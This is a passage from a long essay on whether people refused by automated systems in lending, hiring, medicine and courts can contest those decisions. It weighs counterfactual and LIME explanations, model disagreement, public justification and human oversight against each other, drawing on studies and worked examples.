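| Contestable somewhere | The decision would be wrong for some similar applicant | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Inaccurate somewhere | The model's estimate is off for some similar applicant | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

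Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for three common explanation methods, an applicant who compares an explanation with common sense can get no further than the bottom two rows, even if common sense is right.

Suppose Nora learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got her loan if she had earned 50 more a year. If the bank ought to treat her the same as an otherwise identical applicant who earns 50 more, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but perhaps the bank should refuse them both. In other cases a tiny difference does matter, as when a lender refuses a 17-year-old and accepts an 18-year-old.

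LIME's simple formula may fit the model closely and show that asking for a larger loan raises Nora's chances. If larger loans are in fact riskier, the model's estimates must be wrong for somebody like her. Her own estimate may still be right, and even if it is wrong, the correction may be too small to move her past the threshold.

Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, looks for a condition that is almost enough to settle the decision. For example, it might show that the model refuses 95 per cent of similar applicants who have moved within the past year. Suppose Nora knows that anyone who earns more than 45,000 can afford this loan. If enough similar applicants earn that much and have moved recently, the model must be refusing some of them wrongly. But Nora earns 40,000, so this does not help her show that her own refusal was wrong. If she earned more than 45,000, she could object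 that her income was sufficient without needing the anchor.

Almost every model is wrong in some cases, so an applicant gains little by learning that this one is. How much that matters depends on what she has to prove. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence that shows a serious possibility of error and should trigger a review. They count a decision as contestable if the person has enough evidence to trigger a review. A LIME result that makes no sense might reasonably prompt a lender to look at a case again. But if any odd behavior by the model on similar cases were enough, nearly every refused applicant could demand a review.

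### Evidence that should reverse a refusal

A lender can reach the wrong decision because its model is wrong, the applicant's file contains errors, or the model's features leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues propose a kind of evidence for each problem.

Disagreement among equally good models is evidence against any one of them. Suppose a lender trains 20 equally accurate versions of its model, and 13 refuse Nora while 7 approve her. Whichever decision her features support, at least 7 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 7 in 20 chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants how much the models disagree about them.

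That figure measures how unreliable the lender's procedure is for Nora, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. Since most of the models reject her, the lender could reasonably stand by its decision. Its position would be weaker if 15 of the 20 models approved her and it happened to be using one of the other five. Disagreement among the models is a good reason for a person to review the case, but only sometimes a reason to reverse the decision. The figure would probably not help Tomas, because 20 models that use the same false default are likely to all rate him a bad risk.

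Tomas has a simpler argument. If he proves that the default is not his, and the lender's model approves him without it, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting the model it relies on. To make this argument, he needs to see his file and have someone run the model on the corrected facts.

Huang and Grote describe a similar case. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because outdated figures put her debt-to-income ratio above its limit. If a counterfactual told her the highest ratio the bank accepts, she could work out that hers was already lower. But mistakes like this are more or less random, so no program can reliably pick the counterfactual that exposes them. It is easier and more reliable for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

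A person who finds a mistake may still be unable to get it corrected. *Beyond Explanation* gives the example of a credit bureau that admits an error but leaves the record unchanged. The paper treats opacity as only one of five ways a challenge can fail. A person also needs access to evidence, somewhere to take the complaint, a clear standard for judging it and an effective remedy.

The remaining kind of evidence concerns facts that the model never used. If a detection program flags a student's essay as cheating, she may have handwritten notes and a version history that show she wrote it herself. The program's output may be correct given its inputs, but those inputs leave out her best evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who uses all the evidence optimally makes, on average, no more mistakes than one who ignores some of it.

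The proof does not address the practical problem that people choose which evidence to send. A refused applicant will send the lender her new employment contract but not evidence of her gambling debts, and a reviewer who takes everything at face value may approve too many people. The lender also usually has no model for such evidence, so someone has to judge it, and the applicant has to explain why it changes her chances.

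A person may also need an explanation to know which evidence would help their challenge. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows him that the prediction depends on his vegan diet. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply to him. The counterfactual does not prove the prediction wrong, but without it he might not have thought to mention his illness.

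Providing all this would cost lenders money and might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision under the GDPR would mean little without it, and that automating decisions may be questionable where institutions cannot support challenges to them. Their argument is strongest for showing people their own data, which costs little and reveals little about the model. Training 20 models to the same standards of accuracy and fairness demands much more, and a small lender might do better to have a person check close cases.

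### The explanation a company would rather give

Counterfactuals are more useful when the complaint is discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine that an employer's model rejects Kenji, who would have got the job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The second fact is enough for him to demand a review, without proof that he would have done the job well.

A program that searches for the smallest useful change will probably report the year of experience rather than Kenji's race, because programs designed for recourse leave out what people cannot change. But those features, such as race, sex and age, are often the ones that matter for a challenge. One counterfactual will therefore usually not serve both recourse and a challenge, though there are exceptions. An applicant who learns that using a different web browser would have changed the decision could both install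 one and object that no employer should care which browser she uses.

Checking for discrimination takes many counterfactuals, because a model may treat a combination of features differently from each feature alone. A Black woman might learn that changing only her race or only her sex would not have got her an interview, even though changing both would have. Two yes-or-no features give three combinations to check, five give 31 and ten give 1,023. Each check takes little compute, but the number of checks roughly doubles with every feature added.

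If many counterfactuals are true, whoever sends the letter can choose among them. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, warn that giving people feasible, actionable advice invites this kind of abuse. Kenji's employer could tell him about the missing year of experience, which is true and sounds helpful, and never mention race. He would probably blame his own CV. Unlike the disguised models that fool LIME and SHAP, this requires no technical trick.

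Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that explanations should aim at understanding instead of recourse. This would stop an employer from offering a convenient detail in place of the main reason. Huang and Grote object that the main reason may not be what a rejected job applicant needs. Suppose Kenji's lack of experience counted for more than his race when he was rejected. He still has grounds for a challenge if he would have got the job as a white applicant with everything else the same.

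### Repeated queries and a case worker

*Beyond Explanation* proposes letting people query the model by rerunning a decision with altered inputs, as do Huang and Grote. Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after a personality test, might have asked whether a better test score or more work experience would have changed the result. He would have chosen the counterfactuals himself instead of seeing only those the employer selected.

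They accept that the number of queries has to be limited, because someone with enough answers can reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information. Very few answers are enough to reconstruct a simple model. The formula Nora's bank uses has only three unknown numbers, so anyone who knew its general form could work them out from the risks for three well-chosen applications. A bank that answered only "approve" or "refuse" would reveal less about its model, but applicants would also learn less from each answer.

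People who can make only a few queries have to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows his own life but not which part of it matters. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but might not have seen its relevance to the test. Even the right answer would not have proved his case, because he also had to connect his illness with his score and show that the illness did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to show this, but another applicant with the same score might not have.

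Huang and Grote therefore want case workers, much like Vredenburgh's free experts, to help people choose their queries. A case worker with ten clients who each have ten queries could also test a hundred variations.

This is a good remedy for suspected discrimination, but an inefficient way to find a clerical error. Tomas could use up all his queries on jobs and addresses without learning about the default, which he would see if he looked at his file. Queries also cannot test facts that the model doesn't take as input, such as a student's handwritten notes. Huang and Grote admit that better-off people may be quicker to exploit what they learn about a model, and they leave open how much of a burden is tolerable. A lender could limit the burden by showing every refused applicant the file, accepting new evidence, and reserving case workers for people who still suspect unfair treatment.

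### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Explanations can make people less likely to find mistakes, although all these proposals assume that people who receive better information will use it to find them. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) describes an online experiment with a model that predicted whether law candidates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted failure for every candidate who identified as a Black man and success for everyone else. Adding accurate but irrelevant information to the explanation led people to trust the model more and think better of it in other ways.

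Those explanations were accurate, so requiring accuracy would not have prevented the effect. A letter full of true details about a lender's data and testing might reassure an applicant about a model that had treated him unfairly.

Explanations with no content may also reassure people. Eiband, Buschek and Krémer had 30 people try a food recommendation program in a laboratory. One group got no explanation, one got a real explanation, and one got an empty sentence in the form of an explanation. The empty explanation seemed to produce about as much trust as the real one. With only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result also may not hold for decisions that matter more than a food recommendation, since in the old photocopier experiment an empty reason stopped working when the request was larger.

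A much larger experiment suggests that people care what a reason contains. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three imaginary decisions by public authorities. An asylum seeker had asked to move from Cologne to Hamburg to be near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a student had applied for a master's degree in psychology. Some participants read that an official had decided, others that the decision was automated. They also saw one of five kinds of reason:

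- none at all
- a statement that the decision followed the "applicable regulations"
- the general criteria
- the criteria and how they applied to this person
- the criteria and what would have changed the outcome

Participants thought automated decisions were less fair overall than human ones. Decisions seemed fairer when the reasons given were about the particular person than when the reasons were more formal or abstract, or when no reasons were given. This effect was stronger for automated decisions, and in some cases it practically closed the gap between automated and human decisions.

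This is encouraging for anyone who wants agencies to write proper reasons, but the participants could not check whether the reasons were the real ones. An invented reason that mentioned the asylum seeker's sister might have seemed just as fair. The experiment shows what kind of letter people want to receive, and an agency could use that knowledge to write convincing letters whether or not they give the real reasons.

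### When accuracy competes with explanation

People say they want explanations, but many would give them up for accuracy. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 participants for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was that an AI system be explainable in each of 20 uses, assuming it was accurate. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In later studies, explanations mattered more to people when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce, such as vaccines in a shortage.

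In two further studies, participants moved a slider between a system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In the larger study, of 1,344 Americans, the average answer favoured accuracy. High stakes and scarcity, which had made people value explanations more, also made them more willing to give up explanations for accuracy, although these effects were extremely small in the larger study.

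The preference for accuracy was modest. The average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference, so people differed from one another far more than they leaned towards accuracy. The ends of the slider were also unrealistic. A system that is not at all accurate is useless however well it can be explained, whereas using a readable model for ordinary loan records often loses only around one percentage point of accuracy. A person could prefer accuracy on the slider and still gladly accept that loss. Participants also did not know what the system would decide, so they were not judging as people who had just been refused.

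People who had longer to think gave answers that varied more with the setting. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who met for five days. They voted on three systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability, in two healthcare settings and two others. The jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare. In the other settings they valued explainability as much as accuracy, or more, partly because explanations could help people learn and improve their prospects. Thirty-six people are not a reliable sample of the public, but their votes suggest that people weigh accuracy and explanation differently for a diagnosis than for other decisions, which one general question would not show.

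### Fewer appeals

In November 2026, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported an experiment in which they asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI (ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*). One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. Participants answered on a seven-point scale.

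| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The explanations made people feel respected, and this accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanation and trust. That supports the idea that giving reasons is a way of showing respect. Even with an explanation, the average participant was slightly more inclined to appeal than not.

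A drop in appeals can be good or bad, depending on who stops appealing. Suppose a court makes 100 rulings against people and 10 of them are wrong. If an explanation cuts the share of people who appeal from 50 to 40 per cent, regardless of whether the ruling was right, the court saves time by hearing 10 fewer appeals, but people challenge only four of the wrong rulings instead of five. An explanation that helped people judge their own cases would lead those with correct rulings to appeal less often and those with wrong rulings to appeal more often. Average trust and the average intention to appeal cannot show whether that has happened.

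These experiments also cannot show what people do when a real job, home or sentence is at stake. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of research, found no study of how AI in the British justice system affected the people whose cases it helped to sort, advise on or decide. Evaluations had instead asked the staff who used the tools. A better test would follow real applicants whom a lender had refused, give all of them the usual advice and some of them their files as well, and count how many wrong refusals each group overturned.

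## Whether it is enough to justify the whole system

A bank that cannot explain why it refused one applicant may still be able to show that its model is accurate, that it uses the model for a good purpose and that the mistakes do not fall mainly on one group. Several philosophers think institutions should defend their use of a model in this way instead of explaining each output. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, give a practical reason for moving in that direction. They argue that individual rights in privacy law have burdened ordinary people unreasonably, and that a right to explanation may give them only the illusion of a remedy. They would keep such rights but focus more on impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

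### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have prescribed paracetamol and other medicines without knowing how they work. They gave patients aspirin for nearly a century before anyone found out how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain after half a century of use. The philosopher Alex London argued from such cases in 2019 that it is a mistake to demand explanations for all automated clinical decisions, because when nobody understands the causes well, testing whether something works gives better evidence than a theory of why it should.

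Plausible theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed they were wrong. In another study, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many had expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were developing more cancer and dying more often than the comparison group. A hospital that chose a less accurate model because its reasoning sounded sensible could make a similar mistake.

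The medical argument requires a great deal of testing. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and London would limit a model to particular tasks in the same way. Its developers would have to test it on data from several places, find where it fails, compare it with current practice in a trial that measures what happens to patients, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

The limit to particular tasks matters because a model can be accurate at one task and dangerous when used for another. One model of deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. This was true, but only because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. London concludes from this case that a model should be tested for the decision it will support. But researchers noticed the problem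 because a simpler model, trained on the same records, had learned the pattern as a rule they could read. Testing only catches misuses that somebody thinks to test for, and being able to read a model helps people think of them.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 1,000 patients have a cancer that shows up on a scan, and 50 of them also have scars from earlier surgery. A hospital compares a model with its doctors (the numbers are invented):

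| | Found among 950 patients without scars | Found among 50 patients with scars | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 912 | 20 | 932 |
| Doctors | 855 | 45 | 900 |

The hospital can truthfully say that the model finds more cancers overall than the doctors do. A patient with scars whose cancer it missed can reply that the doctors find nine in ten cancers like hers and the model only four in ten. If the hospital had reported the groups separately, it could have sent patients with scars to a doctor. But someone would first have had to think of grouping patients by scars, and any group contains smaller groups, some with too few patients for a reliable figure.

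The model also missed 38 cancers among the patients without scars. The hospital can cite the model's record as a good answer to patients who object to its use, but when a patient says that the model got her own scan wrong, someone has to look at the scan again to answer her.

### Judging systems by what they do

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), Elanor Taylor argues that people should judge automated decisions by their outcomes rather than by the reasons behind them. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her short loan history made the difference. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she needs to know why that history counts, since it might show how she handles credit or mainly show that she is not rich. But a model has no reasons of its own, and the company often keeps its reasons secret. Taylor thinks that asking such a system to account for itself is like asking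 a cloud why it rained. In her view, if a system consistently favours the rich or supports racist sentencing, that is enough to object to it.

Outsiders can often check outcomes without seeing inside the model, which is an advantage, but outcomes can be ambiguous. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital whose rule is to treat the sickest patients first in a flu outbreak, and which turns Black patients away four times as often as white ones. The hospital is following its rule if the white patients are sicker, but unknowingly breaking it if its tests miss illness in Black patients. The refusal rates are the same in both cases, so somebody has to find out the cause.

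Taylor admits it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve fairness and autonomy. It seems to serve autonomy badly. If Nora learns that her bank refuses 30 per cent of applicants and treats men and women alike, she still does not know what to do before she applies again.

### Certificates from independent bodies

Grote and Paulo (2025) keep only a minimal right to explanation for individuals and leave independent bodies to certify that systems are safe. This division of labour is sensible. A certifier can test a model on 10,000 applications, which Nora cannot do, but it is unlikely to discover that Tomas's file contains another man's default. Tomas would recognise that error at once.

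How little the individual can be told depends on what the certificate covers and how long it lasts. A certificate for one version of a model provides little evidence about the next version, which is fitted to newer records.

A bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A certifier could ask it to lend to a few of them. Suppose the bank refuses applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 20 per cent. For the experiment, it lends to 200 people chosen at random from those with an estimated risk of about 30 per cent, and only 20 of them default. The real risk in that group is then about 10 per cent, so the bank has been refusing people it should have accepted under its own threshold. Without such an experiment, the certificate is based mostly on evidence about people the bank approved.

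### A defence that the public can reject

Pamuk wants government officials to defend their systems in public. She distinguishes five things they could justify: the individual decision, the rule behind it, the goal the developers chose, how well they trained the model to reach that goal, and the system's effects on society. Explanation programs deal with the decision and the rule. Pamuk thinks officials should concentrate on the goal, the training and the effects, which people can discuss without following the model's calculations.

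Lazar asks whether power is exercised through proper procedures, and Binns asks for principles that all reasonable people could accept. Pamuk expects officials to give reasons that many citizens will dispute, and to face hearings, protests and possibly dismissal if they fail to persuade the public.

Pamuk's best example is the British government's replacement for the school-leaving exams it cancelled during the Covid-19 pandemic. An algorithm (not a machine learning model) predicted each pupil's grades from the school's past results, the teachers' ranking of its pupils and earlier exam results. Almost 40 per cent of pupils received lower grades than they expected, and good pupils at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years, so people could trace the unfairness to that choice.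 After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts. According to Pamuk, the algorithm had proper authorisation and broke no law, so it would have passed a purely legal review.

The government's account of the whole system also answered many pupils' individual complaints. A pupil at a school with weak past results could see from it that her grade depended partly on the results of earlier pupils. But if her teacher had entered her rank incorrectly, a statement about grade inflation would not have shown her the error.

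The same limit applies to a policy the US State Department announced in March 2025. The department uses AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups, and revokes the visas of students identified this way. Pamuk argues that the public needs to know how developers defined such support, whose posts they used as examples, and how many mistaken revocations the government will accept to catch one sympathiser. She warns that telling students which phrases to avoid would frighten them out of lawful speech. Yet a student who has lost her visa needs to know which post the government relied on, since someone else may have written it. That student would need to challenge the decision in court, and Pamuk treats political accountability as an addition to such challenges.

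A public defence also protects some people better than others. The exam algorithm angered pupils and parents across the country, many of whom could vote. Foreign students cannot vote, and most citizens may be content with a system that treats those students badly.

### Accurate predictions and legitimate decisions

All these proposals treat accuracy as important. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024) that optimising accuracy does not make decisions about people legitimate. Their criticism is of systems that use machine learning to predict what an individual will do and then base a decision on the prediction. They chose eight consequential examples, including COMPAS, and found the same set of objections applied to every one.

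One objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a defendant will miss his court date. A judge might detain him, but a bus ticket would work better if his only problem is getting there. The model's accuracy does not help the judge choose between the two. Another objection is that developers often predict something other than what matters. Courts care about crime, but the records show arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol.

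Wang and her co-authors conclude that developers should bear the burden of showing that such a system is not harmful. This is compatible with London's argument, because a medical trial measures whether patients do better, not only whether a prediction comes true. But their conclusion counts against institutions that claim the credibility of medical testing when their only evidence is that a system scored well on old records.

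### Reasons for the particular decision

Muralidharan and Savulescu also prefer justification to explanation, but their proposal concerns single decisions. They imagine adding to an opaque model a second program that would generate a justification for each output from medical knowledge, ethics and the facts of the case.

In one example, Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy could give him a few more years, but it would cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite, and sharing food with his community is a large part of what makes his life worth living. A model recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, which happens to correlate with relevant facts. His doctor, Susan, had favoured chemotherapy. If Dave and Susan learned only that the model had counted his ethnicity, they might reject good advice. Nor could Susan tell whether this was one of the model's mistakes if she knew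 only that it was usually right. If she were given an argument about the importance of shared meals to Dave, she would see what she had overlooked in her own notes, and Dave could say whether it was true of him.

A bank cannot rely so easily on such arguments. Muralidharan and Savulescu describe Sam, a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, who receives a letter saying he needed 720. The model accepts similar white applicants with much lower scores. Either standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so nothing in Sam's letter looks wrong. They propose comparing the justifications in many cases. This would work for Sam because his letter gives a number. It would work less well if the bank cited job changes in one letter and low savings in the next, as in the case of the language model that was swayed by Nora's name. Either way, their proposal means a justification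 for one decision can be trusted only after someone has checked the system.

Programs such as LIME also offer an explanation of a single decision. Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen called them "fool's gold" in 2023, and Babic and colleagues repeat the criticism. Because LIME's simple formula fits the model only near a single case, it can give the same factors different weights for two applicants refused by the same lender. Both applicants expect to learn why the lender refused them, and they may trust it less when they discover they received an approximation.

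*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximations can still improve people's working understanding of a model, make clinicians who use it more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. This is a fair defence of giving these programs to a doctor who knows their limits, but a much weaker defence of presenting their output in a refusal letter as the reason for the decision.

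### A scan

Ankolekar opens *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* with a system that flags a nodule on a lung scan. A patient may well ask why, but she can do little with an account of how the model processed the image. It would help her more to hear that about 8 in 100 people with such a finding have cancer (an invented figure) and that a second scan in three months will usually show whether the nodule is cancerous. Ankolekar wants hospitals to ask whether patients can use an explanation, not just whether they got one.

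Here a defence of the whole system can replace an explanation of the individual output. Lazar's reasons for tolerating opacity in medicine apply, and the patient can also refuse treatment. Blackman reviews the medical debate and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that cannot be explained. The patient still needs to know her doctor's reasons for recommending an operation, because those reasons depend on what she values, as they did for Dave.

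### A loan

A lender can answer some questions for all its applicants at once. It can publish which facts it uses, why each is relevant, how often the model is wrong and how it treats different groups. Nora does not need a personal letter explaining why missed payments predict default.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, sees a problem with requiring even this much. If people already know which considerations are acceptable, he argues, they hardly need machine learning. Babic and colleagues answer that a law school might know that only college grades and an entrance test should count without knowing how to weigh them. Similarly, a lender can choose which facts to use and let training set the weights. If it keeps the model readable, it can also tell each applicant how the weights applied to her.

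Nora cannot learn from the public account which of the published facts counted against her, and Tomas cannot learn from it that his file is wrong. Their interests also differ from the bank's, since the bank may be content with a mistake that loses it one customer. A defence of the system can shorten the letter, but the applicant still needs the main grounds for her refusal and a copy of the record.

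### A criminal sentence

Suppose a state shows that 60 of every 100 offenders with a high risk score are arrested again within two years. A judge who adds a year to the sentence of everyone with a high score also adds it for the 40 who would not have been arrested again. More accurate predictions would reduce that number, but an offender could still object that his punishment should depend on what he did. He may be wrong, since many legal systems allow judges to consider future danger. But the judge has to answer him by saying how much weight danger deserves in his case, compared with his age, his remorse and the seriousness of the crime.

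The evidence is also weaker than in medicine, for the reason Lazar gives about bail. A bank can improve its evidence by lending to a few people it would normally refuse, but a court could not decently free prisoners at random for the same purpose.

Grant and colleagues would add that the judge owes consideration to the offender himself, and being right about most people does not fulfil that duty. A state that uses risk scores should still have to defend them publicly, because a badly designed score affects every defendant. But even an excellent defence of the score does not remove the judge's duty to give reasons for the sentence. A prison sentence seems to need an individual explanation, even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right that few decisions do.

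### Whether a signature restores the reasons

Many institutions try to avoid the problem by having a person approve the model's output. The doctor, loan officer or judge who signs can then give reasons in the ordinary way. This approach works only if that person would refuse to sign when the model is wrong.

Healthcare in Europe's *Between AI law and patient reality* reports that wrong AI suggestions sway clinicians at every level of experience. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to about 46 per cent. All of them could see the images and were trained to read them.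 If a patient had asked for an explanation of a wrong rating, the radiologist would probably have given a professional account of the image, even though they would likely have rated it differently without the suggestion.

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect there, a model scores the risk to the child and a call screener decides whether to investigate. Pamuk cites research by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, who found that the screeners reduced racial disparities because they mistrusted the scores. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9 percentage points, and would have been 20 if the county had followed the model alone. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced some wrong scores, and found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores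 than the correct ones.

The screeners had advantages that many people who approve a model's outputs lack. They had heard the caller's account, while the model used public records such as court and welfare files. They also used the tool every day and could learn where it went wrong. An officer who sees only the score and the data behind it has much less basis for disagreeing with the score.

Judges do depart from scores, though not always in ways the designers intended. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied courts in Virginia that gave judges a risk score at sentencing. Judges tended to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they were often lenient to young defendants whom the tool rated as high-risk. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear fall in reoffending. The judges may have been right to be lenient to young defendants, but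 the state could not defend the sentences by citing the score's accuracy, because they also depended on the judges' decisions.

Institutions have to test the people and the model as one system. A bank could slip 50 files with deliberately wrong scores into its loan officers' work. If the officers accept 45 of those scores, their review adds very little, and the bank should stop telling applicants that a person decided.

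The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* points out that real oversight needs a certain degree of explainability. A human signature therefore does not make explanations unnecessary. An overseer who cannot tell what an output is based on is in the same position as Herbert, the manager who did not know whether to trust the hiring system or himself.

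It also matters when a judge sees the risk score. She could first write down the sentence she thinks right and her reasons for it. If she changes the sentence after seeing the score, she has to say what the score added, and the defendant's lawyer can dispute that. If she doesn't change it, her written reasons are the ones she acted on.
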